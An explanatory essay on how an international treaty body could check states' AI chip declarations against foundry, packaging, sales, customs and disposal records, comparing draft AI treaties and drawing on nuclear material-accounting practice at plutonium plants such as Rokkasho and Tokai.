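# Checking AI chip declarations against fabrication and shipment records

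## What a chip declaration states and which records can test it

AI chips are processors that quickly perform, in parallel, the matrix multiplications that modern artificial intelligence depends on. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading AI system takes many thousands of these chips, so several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling them. Under such an agreement, each state would file a formal declaration listing the numbers, types and locations of the AI chips it holds, and an international organisation (the treaty body) would check it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to come under control through these declarations when states join.

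Some of the checking is simple, at least in principle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras so that declared chips do not leave. If a state declares 10,000 chips in a building, a count can establish whether they are there, but it can't detect chips in a building the state didn't declare.

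### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if the items on it exist where the state says they are, and complete if the state has left out nothing that it had a duty to declare. In an article by its former official Richard Hooper, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, acknowledged that its system had been reliable on declared material but, until the early 1990s, had only a limited ability to judge completeness. Inspectors had tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete. After a clandestine weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, the agency dropped that assumption and began to compare each state's declarations with everything else it knew. It checks, for example, whether a country's overall production, imports and inventories of nuclear material fit the uses implied by its declared programme.

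The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state was obliged to declare but did not. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency's remit covers all such material. A chip treaty would need a similar clause. Without one, a state could answer any question about missing chips by pointing out that they were never on its list.

A treaty body could look for undeclared chips by searching for hidden data centres or by tracing chips forward from the factory. Scher and Thiergart favour starting at the factory. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues similarly that if any secret production or removal of chips would have been detected, then few chips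 can have reached undeclared places. Both approaches depend on someone having kept usable records along the supply chain.

### From wafer to scrap

No single company tracks an AI chip through its whole life. The records pass from firm to firm, and the unit they use changes with nearly every transfer.

| Step | Who keeps the record | What it covers | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Foundry | Wafers made for each customer | Wafers |
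| Wafer test | Foundry or test firm | Working and failed dies | Dies |
| Packaging | Packaging firm, memory makers | Packages finished and scrapped, memory delivered | Packaging wafers, packages, gigabytes |
| Sale | Chip designer | Invoices, stock, revenue | Packaged chips, dollars |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Parts used, machines built | Boards, servers, racks |
| Distribution | Distributor | Purchases and resales | Servers, dollars |
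| Border crossing | Customs and licensing offices | Entries by tariff code, licences | Dollars, sometimes items |
| Use | Data centre operator | Equipment register | Servers, chips |
| Retirement | Operator, recycler | Disposal papers | Servers, weight |

A chip starts at a foundry, a company that fabricates chips designed by others. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design, and mostly Asian firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea, manufacture the chips. The foundry prints the circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. Each wafer provides dozens of usable AI dies, which are the individual pieces of silicon cut from it. Some dies fail the wafer test, and the share that works is called the yield.

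The next step is packaging. High-end AI chips are usually packaged with TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which joins one or more dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The packaged chip is what most people mean by "an AI chip" and what a state would declare. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, estimates that testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and final testing take about another eight.

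Estimating the number of chips from a wafer count therefore requires several assumptions. Suppose a foundry records 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, 80% of the dies work, each package needs two, and 95% of packages survive assembly. That makes 22,800 chips. If only 70% of the dies work, the total is 19,950, an eighth fewer. The foundry knows its own yield but outsiders usually do not, so a treaty body would want the test results as well as the wafer count.

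Memory purchases provide a second way to estimate the same number, using records from different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* gives 288 gigabytes of HBM for Nvidia's B300 chip and 141 for the older H200. A delivery of 288 million gigabytes is enough for a million B300s or about two million H200s, and a designer that reported far fewer chips than its memory purchases allow would need to explain the difference. Few firms would have to share their records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

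After packaging, much of the public data is in dollars. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates units by dividing reported revenue among products and applying an estimated average selling price. Further upstream, wafer counts also have to be estimated from revenue. TSMC reported $8.01 billion of revenue from its 3-nanometre wafers, for all customers, in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 a wafer, that is about 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. A treaty body with access to the actual invoices could avoid these estimates, which is a good reason to write such access into the treaty.

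Chips can also appear in a foundry's output before they appear in the vendor's sales, because the vendor holds them in inventory. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 listed $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost, which is well below the sale price. Epoch AI, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s on hand at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the US approved exports. Subtracting Nvidia's sales from TSMC's output at that time would have made these chips seem to be missing.

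Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, which they sell to many buyers, either directly or through distributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes collecting sales records for the previous few years from chip makers, distributors and server vendors, so that authorities could compare declared clusters with purchases. Domestic authorities would have the complete records, while international inspectors might only spot-check samples.

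Governments collect customs data, which are hard to use here because officials drew up the tariff codes for other purposes. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) use three codes, covering servers, baseboards, graphics cards and other parts, and warn that all three include goods unrelated to AI. The United States has a separate code for GPUs, but imports under it are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most GPUs cross the border inside larger products. Two countries may also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade under the three codes combined, but the US put most of it under one code while Taiwan put more under each of the other two.

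In that case the totals at least agreed, but they do not always. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling.

Licensing offices can hold better information than customs offices, because an exporter has to tell them what the goods are and who will get them. What their files cover depends on current policy. Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US if the exporter files reports. The rule also narrows the ways in which foundries and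 packaging firms may treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as uncontrolled, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which gives foundries more reason to find out who their customers are.

Customs records don't cover chips that a state makes and uses at home. For these, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes on-site inspections of fabrication plants, to compare what a plant can produce with what the state has declared. Retirements are even harder to check, because when an operator scraps a broken server, the only evidence may be the operator's own disposal papers.

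### The balance

With these records a treaty body can work out how many chips a state ought to have:

*expected holdings = opening inventory + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements*

*chips unaccounted for = expected holdings − declared holdings*

Nuclear accountants make a similar subtraction and call the result "material unaccounted for". The opening inventory is the stock present when the accounts begin, and it cannot be worked out from records of later flows. Large AI chips are a fairly recent product, so the treaty body could choose a starting date when the stock was negligible and add up the flows since then. It would then rely on several years of invoices that were kept for other purposes.

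If a state starts the year with 100,000 chips, makes 20,000, imports 50,000, exports 10,000 and scraps 5,000, and every record is exact, it should end the year with 155,000. If it declares only 150,000, then 5,000 are unaccounted for. An inspector who visited every declared site would count 150,000 chips and conclude that the declaration was correct.

The most obvious explanation is that the state has hidden 5,000 chips, but late paperwork or a wrong import figure could also produce the gap. The chips may have cleared customs on 29 December and been entered in the data centre's register in January, after the date of the declaration. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, similar delays are likely throughout the chain. It assumes ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the chip, within a range of eight to fourteen. A gap caused by late paperwork should close in the next period, so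 it is worth waiting to see whether it does. The import figure could also be wrong. If customs recorded 6,250 servers and the treaty body assumed eight chips in each, it would have counted 50,000 imported chips. If 1,250 of those servers held only four, the true number would be 45,000 and there would be no gap.

The result can also be negative. If the state declared 158,000 chips, that would be 3,000 more than the records account for, and the treaty body would learn that its records miss some of the ways chips arrive.

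That possibility is the serious weakness of the method. Suppose the same state has also smuggled in 30,000 chips that no customs office recorded, and declares none of them. Expected holdings stay at 155,000, declared holdings at 150,000 and the gap at 5,000, while the state now hides 35,000. Put generally, and ignoring unrecorded losses:

*hidden chips = chips unaccounted for + chips acquired off the books*

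The balance measures only the first term on the right. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists several ways a state could add to the second term: under-reporting the output of declared machines, running undeclared machines inside a declared plant, or (in theory) building a whole plant in secret. To counter under-reporting, the paper suggests installing instruments on the chip-making machines.

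Diversion is the movement of chips away from their declared place or use. A count will reveal chips taken from a declared data centre, because they are still on the books, but not chips taken from a facility that was supposed to destroy them, because the books already list those as gone. In the example, a state that claimed 10,000 retirements instead of 5,000 would bring its gap to zero.

How well outsiders can test a declared figure depends on who recorded it. Imports and exports also appear in the foreign trading partner's invoices and customs records, but domestic production and retirements may be documented only in the state's own records. Outsiders can therefore test most of the balance for a country that buys all its chips from foreign vendors, whereas for a country with its own foundries, the most important figure may be one it supplied itself. Serial records would help check both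 production and retirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a registry of unique chip identifiers that would let a treaty body follow individual chips from fabrication to destruction instead of comparing totals.

### Chips and computing capacity

A balance in chips treats every chip as equal, though their computing capacity differs greatly. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

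Chip counts and computing capacity can diverge quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 units, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A state could exploit this difference by importing 10,000 TPUv7s and declaring 10,000 H100s. The chip count would match, but 13,000 H100e of capacity would be undeclared.

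H100e reduces a chip to one number, its peak 8-bit arithmetic performance. This leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for inference, when a finished AI model is answering users. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The choice of number format matters too. IFP, an American think tank, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are substantially more powerful than the H100's generation when the comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic. Setting a treaty's limit in H100e would mean accepting these choices about what to measure. The treaty's accountants could still keep a separate balance for each model of chip and convert to H100e only when they compare a state's total with the limit.

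## Draft agreements that would require states to account for AI chips

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several designs for the chip accounting that a treaty would need. Two are draft treaties, and the others describe what inspectors would check and how. They differ on how large a holding a state may leave out of its declaration, and on how much of a company's sales ledger a rival state may read.

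### Accounts on the nuclear model

Mauricio Baker wrote the earliest of these designs as an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker labeled it "not a policy suggestion" and meant it to show that inspectors could check chip accounts mainly with methods that had already worked in nuclear arms control.

This hypothetical treaty requires each state to notify an international organisation of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, and to update the list regularly. Chips may only be in production plants, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large stock of chips anywhere else is therefore a violation, regardless of how the chips are used.

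The checks are meant to detect two violations: holding many chips at undeclared locations, and holding many chips that lack required design features, such as the identifier. Only the first concerns whether a declaration is complete. Baker lists the ways a chip could reach an undeclared location and gives checks for each.

| How chips could go missing | Checks |
|---|---|
| A plant makes more than it reports | Instruments on the machines, purchases of materials, monitored exits |
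| A declared plant contains undeclared machines | Inspections, comparison of the building with its plans, suppliers' sales |
| A state builds a secret plant | Satellites, suppliers' sales, inspections of suspect sites |
| An operator removes chips from a data centre or store | Random checks of identifiers, cameras |
| Someone removes chips in transit | Cameras, random checks at the destination |
| A state falsely reports chips as destroyed | Inspectors at the destruction, or a long storage period beforehand |

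The storage period in the last row is meant to ensure that old chips are obsolete before anyone can divert them. Baker also suggests that data centres keep chips for a minimum time after delivery. Otherwise, an operator who could not present a chip could always claim to have just shipped it elsewhere.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. They would pick identifiers at random from the state's list and ask the operator to produce those chips. For one round of checks, Baker's formula for the number they need is:

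*chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

Here N is the number of chips on the list, M is the number a state would have to divert for a serious violation, and p is the desired probability of catching at least one. Suppose a state lists a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being in its place. If they pick 230, the chance that all of them are there is 0.99 to the power of 230, or about 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Baker uses a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion chips worldwide and estimates that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year. Baker's rough estimate for the IAEA's physical inventories is 140,000 items a year.

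Because the sample comes from the state's own list, it can only expose chips that the state once declared. Baker's wider argument has a similar limit. It assumes that a chip can reach an undeclared location only if someone makes it in secret or moves it from a declared one, which is true only of chips made after the accounts open. If a company bought chips openly in 2024 and its government left them out of the first declaration, the checks in the table would miss them, because nobody made them in secret or moved them from a declared site.

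Inspectors would have to find such chips where they are. Baker's appendix relies on satellites, purchases of data-centre equipment, human sources and inspections of suspect sites. In nuclear inspections, the decisive lead has usually come from outside the inspectorate. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, the investigation started mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council.

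### Tracking chips or looking for data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips largely because a government could split them among many sites. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more (their illustrative figure), a state determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A state could also use power sources that outsiders can't easily monitor, such as naval reactors. The US Navy alone has at least 100, and each can supply tens of megawatts or more.

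This gets harder every year because chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. At that rate, a site with the same computing capacity would need only about 1.5 megawatts three years later.

They also argue that data centres are the wrong thing to regulate. More than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A duty to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, many with no AI chips in them and some running classified government networks. Inspectors would have to negotiate access just to find out whether there were AI chips inside. But fewer than 20 plants fabricate the cutting-edge chips, so inspectors could start there and follow each new chip through documents that record every transfer. *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds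 that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to use small ones.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much a state could hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, suggests that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100e. It is unclear whether they could locate those of 1,000, and finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and Thiergart's sites of 5,000 fall in the uncertain range. They would also monitor data centres, and think looking for buildings may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter.

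I find the case for tracking new chips strong, but

 it does little for the existing stock. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips are already in use and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. They expect new laws, political will and the small number of producers to help locate "a significant fraction". If five million chips existed and governments found 95% of them, the remaining 250,000 would be enough for two of the 100,000-chip training runs described above.

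The MIRI researchers argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. They therefore reject the argument that old chips will soon matter little because rapid production growth will make them a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

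### Two treaty texts

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Its website has a treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The MIRI draft shares much of that text's wording, including most of the rules on declarations.

Both drafts oblige a state to declare every "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s that is either in one place or connected by a fast network. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. According to the notes to the book's treaty, they would need about two years to complete a training run of the size that the treaty bans.

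Each state has 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into monitored facilities, although private owners may keep ownership. In the same period, it must file a register with the "location, type, quantity, serial or other unique identifiers where available", and then update it at least every 90 days. A state may leave out identifiers it doesn't have, in which case the treaty body can compare totals but can't match those individual chips to a vendor's list.

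The rules on retirement are stricter. Broken and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by falsely claiming to have retired them.

Monitoring of new chips starts at fabrication and covers memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors follow the chips until a declared data centre has installed them, and a plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The book's notes offer a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. Inspectors would still have to visit plants to check compliance with the ban.

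The main differences are in who controls the system.

| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members | United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Transfers of chips | Treaty body must have the chance to observe | Treaty body must approve |
| Test for a covered cluster | Computing capacity | Computing capacity or memory |
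| World chip production | No cap | Council may set an annual cap |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site, which the host state must open within 24 hours. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto these visits, including those to their own territory. If sales records implied that the United States had 50,000 more chips than it had declared, China could ask for an inspection and the American council member could veto it. China would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the draft explicitly protects. The book's treaty avoids this problem, but only if the major powers agree to let a majority of 15 states send inspectors into their data centres.

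### Gaps that break no rule

The threshold of 16 H100s complicates the balance because governments don't have to declare smaller holdings, which still appear in vendors' records. If 2,000 laboratories and firms in a country each own eight H100s, the records will show 16,000 more chips than the register, even though everyone has obeyed the treaty. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would bring the gap to 26,000. The treaty body could not tell how much of that gap came from exempt chips without knowing how many small holdings to expect.

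The MIRI researchers don't expect many of these "loose" chips, and they ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor small sales. Requiring vendors to report the total number of chips they sell in small orders would help with the accounting, and they wouldn't need to name the buyers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, has a less demanding goal. Its six-layer verification scheme aims to oversee uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A treaty limited to activity on that scale could tolerate a larger unexplained gap between declarations and records.

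The MIRI draft's articles allow 120 days for the whole register, but its appendix on locating chips sets out a longer timeline. Authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those of 16 to 100 within two years. Even an honest state's first register would therefore probably be incomplete. The gap should shrink with each update, and the treaty body would have reason to investigate if it stopped shrinking early.

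### Who would see the sales records

That appendix compares eleven methods of locating chips. For foreign verifiers, it rates supply-chain tracking as very useful for clusters of 16 or more H100s, and satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. Between those sizes, verifiers would have to rely heavily on sales records.

The designs differ on who would keep these records. Scher and Thiergart want the firms in the supply chain to document each transfer and period of storage, and data-centre operators to register their chips with a central regulator. The MIRI draft's split between full records for domestic authorities and samples for foreign inspectors appears only in its commentary. Its articles are broader, giving inspectors "timely access to relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records" without mentioning samples. Negotiators would have to decide whether to limit foreign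 inspectors to samples.

Inspectors' chance of finding a hidden shipment depends a lot on how they sample invoices. A vendor might have 100,000 invoices covering a million chips, including one invoice for 10,000 chips that went to a hidden site. If inspectors read 1,000 invoices at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing that invoice. If they instead pick 230 chips at random and read the invoice for each, the chance is 90%, because the order contains 1% of all the chips. They would still have to notice that the buyer's chips were missing from the register.

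Neither method works if the state can remove the invoice before inspectors arrive. Inspectors should therefore have the vendor's sales and stock totals, even if they see few individual invoices. If an order were missing, those totals would add up to fewer chips than the foundry had made.

Full access to sales records would be simpler than sampling, but it would reveal vendors' customers and prices. Both treaty texts require the treaty body to protect commercial secrets. The MIRI draft adds that the body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The U.S. and Chinese governments could therefore each read whatever the other country's vendors handed over. Sampling would then be the main protection for commercial secrets, because the treaty body can't pass on records it never received. The book's treaty has no such clause, so its treaty body could in principle hold complete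 records in confidence, though states would have to trust it not to leak them.

Baker's 2023 study is fairly optimistic that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These are good precedents for declaring a data centre's location, but weaker ones for showing a company's order book to the government of its competitors.

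### Foundries and vendors in interested states

American and Taiwanese companies, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, hold much of the evidence about China's imports, and China might dispute it. When the American declaration is being checked, the key vendor, Nvidia, is subject to the government that made the declaration. TSMC's production records provide an outside check, because if Nvidia deleted a secret order from its own records, they would no longer match TSMC's.

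That check depends on Taiwan, whose status the MIRI researchers recognise as a complication. They note that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they propose a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent is useful, but it is awkward because the United States would be one of the two states in a chip treaty with the most at stake in the result.

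China also has a growing chip industry, and the foundry, vendor and buyer of its chips may all be Chinese. To address this, all the designs would send inspectors into the plants. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, while Baker's instruments and monitored exits would produce evidence that doesn't come from the company's books. The MIRI draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor the exits of certain plants for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles. Chips are much harder to recognise than missiles. According to the draft, a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, but inspectors should be able to identify current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory.

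### Classified purchases

Neither treaty text exempts military or intelligence agencies from declaring their chips. But under the MIRI draft, sensitive sites may have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and Thiergart hope that tracking chips will give inspectors less reason to enter classified buildings that contain none, but they accept that monitoring military data centres would carry security risks.

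The MIRI researchers rely on the supply chain to find classified purchases that a state doesn't declare, because they expect that even secret programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This seems likely for chips from Nvidia, but the invoice may name a contractor or distributor instead of the agency, so inspectors would also need records of later resales. This method doesn't work for smuggled chips, and the researchers estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

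They also concede that a domestic search for chips may not be convincing if the government is the one hiding them. Baker and colleagues make it a separate task to verify that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. They consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence useful for all their verification tasks, and think states could introduce them with relatively little preparation. However, they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the chips and how loyal they are, and other states may have trouble checking evidence that comes from one country's intelligence service.

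## Plutonium plants: how material unaccounted for is calculated and how large it gets

Nuclear inspectors have long made a comparison similar to that of expected and declared chips. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has compared how much plutonium and uranium civil nuclear plants should contain with how much they do contain, to find out whether a state has diverted any to weapons. At plants that process plutonium, the two figures rarely match, even when nobody has taken anything. The larger this ordinary mismatch, the more a state could take without it showing in the accounts.

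### Drawing up the balance

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets out the basic rules. It makes accountancy a "measure of fundamental importance". For each part of a plant, inspectors have to state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The plant's operator does most of the measuring, the state reports the results, and inspectors check them with their own measurements.

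For accounting, a plant is divided into material balance areas. An area can be a whole plant or part of one, as long as the operator can measure everything inside it and everything that crosses its boundary. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can check what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. Chip foundries would probably want a similar arrangement.

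At intervals, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring or estimating all the material in the area. The time between two inventories is the balance period. The IAEA then calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) as:

*MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory*

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 105 kg, the book inventory is 110 kg and MUF is 5 kg. The formula for chips unaccounted for has the same form, with the declared holdings in place of the closing inventory.

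Each closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory, so a mistake in it affects two balances in opposite directions. If the operator misses 3 kg in the December inventory, this year's MUF is 3 kg too high and next year's is 3 kg too low. This is one reason to add up MUF over several years as well as looking at each year. The running total also helps expose a state that takes a little every year.

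### How measurement errors add up

All four terms in the equation are measured with some error, so MUF would vary around zero even if no plutonium were missing. Sigma, the standard deviation, describes the usual size of an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them are smaller than two sigma.

To find the sigma of MUF, accountants square the sigma of each term, which gives its variance, and add the variances. This works when the errors are independent, and it makes no difference whether a term is added or subtracted:

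*σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)*

If the sigmas in the example are 1 kg for each inventory and 6 kg each for additions and removals, the variances add up to 1 + 36 + 36 + 1 = 74, and the sigma of the MUF is the square root of that, 8.6 kg. Adding the four sigmas directly would give 14 kg, which is too high because independent errors partly cancel. An MUF of 5 kg is well within the normal range, so it is not evidence of a loss.

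The cancellation only works for random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next. Systematic errors stay the same over a series of measurements, for example when an instrument is miscalibrated. A plant might measure 8,000 kg of plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, with an error of 1%, or 0.2 kg, on each batch. If the errors are random, the variance of the total is 400 × 0.04 = 16, and sigma is only 4 kg. If miscalibration makes every batch read 0.2 kg too high, the total is wrong by 80 kg.

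Measuring every batch ten times would shrink the random error further but would not change the 80 kg systematic error. Operators can estimate a systematic error by measuring reference samples with known contents and then correct for it, but some unknown bias usually remains.

The IAEA publishes two sets of figures for the accuracy it expects. The International Target Values give the random and systematic errors that a laboratory should achieve in a single measurement, and the agency updates them regularly. An older set, which dates from the 1970s, gives the error to expect when closing a whole balance:

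| Type of facility | Expected sigma |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. A large plant handles so much plutonium that 1% of it is enough for several bombs, even though the 1% figure for reprocessing is far lower than the 25% for waste.

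### How much could go missing

Inspectors investigate when MUF exceeds an alarm threshold. Two probabilities describe how well the threshold works. The false alarm rate is the chance that measurement error will cause MUF to exceed the threshold when no material is missing. The detection probability is the chance that MUF will exceed the threshold when a given amount is missing. Raising the threshold reduces both probabilities.

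The relevant benchmark is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, including an allowance for losses during manufacture.

A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with a 1% error has a sigma of 80 kg. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 sigma, or about 132 kg. If exactly 132 kg were missing, measurement error would push MUF below the threshold half the time. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be 1.645 sigma above the threshold, for a total of 3.29 sigma. That is about 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities.

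| Plutonium missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The annual balance is close to useless for detecting a loss of 8 kg. It would raise an alarm 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

The example is about the size of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which could produce up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year according to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002). Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisited Miller's work and found little progress, since the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001. The agency's 2022 glossary lists the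 same figure.

Sigma grows with the amount of plutonium a plant handles, while a bomb still needs the same 8 kg. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that Japan's older Tokai plant separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004. With a 1% error, the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would be about 8.5 kg, very close to the goal. A method that works tolerably at a small plant can therefore fail badly at one thirty times as large.

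Lyman suggests accepting more false alarms, as people do at airport security. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the threshold in the example falls to about 67 kg, but the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss rises to only 23%. Inspectors would investigate an honest plant about once every five years and still miss most diversions of that size. The IAEA generally prefers a low false alarm rate and gives 1% as an example, which would raise the threshold to 186 kg.

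A state can remove plutonium, keep its records honest and hope that the loss will pass for measurement error. Inspectors call this diversion into MUF. The state can also overstate how much plutonium it has thrown away. Reporting an extra 20 kg in waste would lower MUF by 20 kg, and with a 25% error on stored waste, the false figure might be difficult to disprove. Similarly, a state could falsely claim to have scrapped chips, which also lowers the book figure.

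### Plutonium in the equipment at Tokai

The formula for sigma covers only errors in measurements that were taken. Some of the largest discrepancies have come from plutonium that was on the floor, in one case, or that nobody was measuring properly.

The first of these was at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, which makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, powder began to build up in the gloveboxes, the sealed chambers where staff handle it. By 1994, according to Lyman, MUF had grown to about 69 kg.

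The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, put the amount at 70 kg, or 10% of the plutonium the plant handled in a year. That implies about 700 kg a year, for which the IAEA's 0.5% standard would give a sigma of 3.5 kg. An error of that size in the same direction every year for six years would total only 21 kg. Measurement error could not explain 69 kg, so the question was whether all of it was in the gloveboxes.

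The operator had worked with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on instruments that could measure the powder from outside the gloveboxes. The measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or around 10 kg on a total of 69 kg. They could confirm that the equipment held a lot of plutonium but couldn't rule out that 8 kg had gone somewhere else. The IAEA therefore wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and remove the powder, but the operator resisted.

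This was discussed quietly for years. The Nuclear Control Institute made it public on 9 May 1994 by releasing a letter to the US Secretary of State, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported at the time. Japanese officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified it in April, according to the anti-nuclear network WISE.

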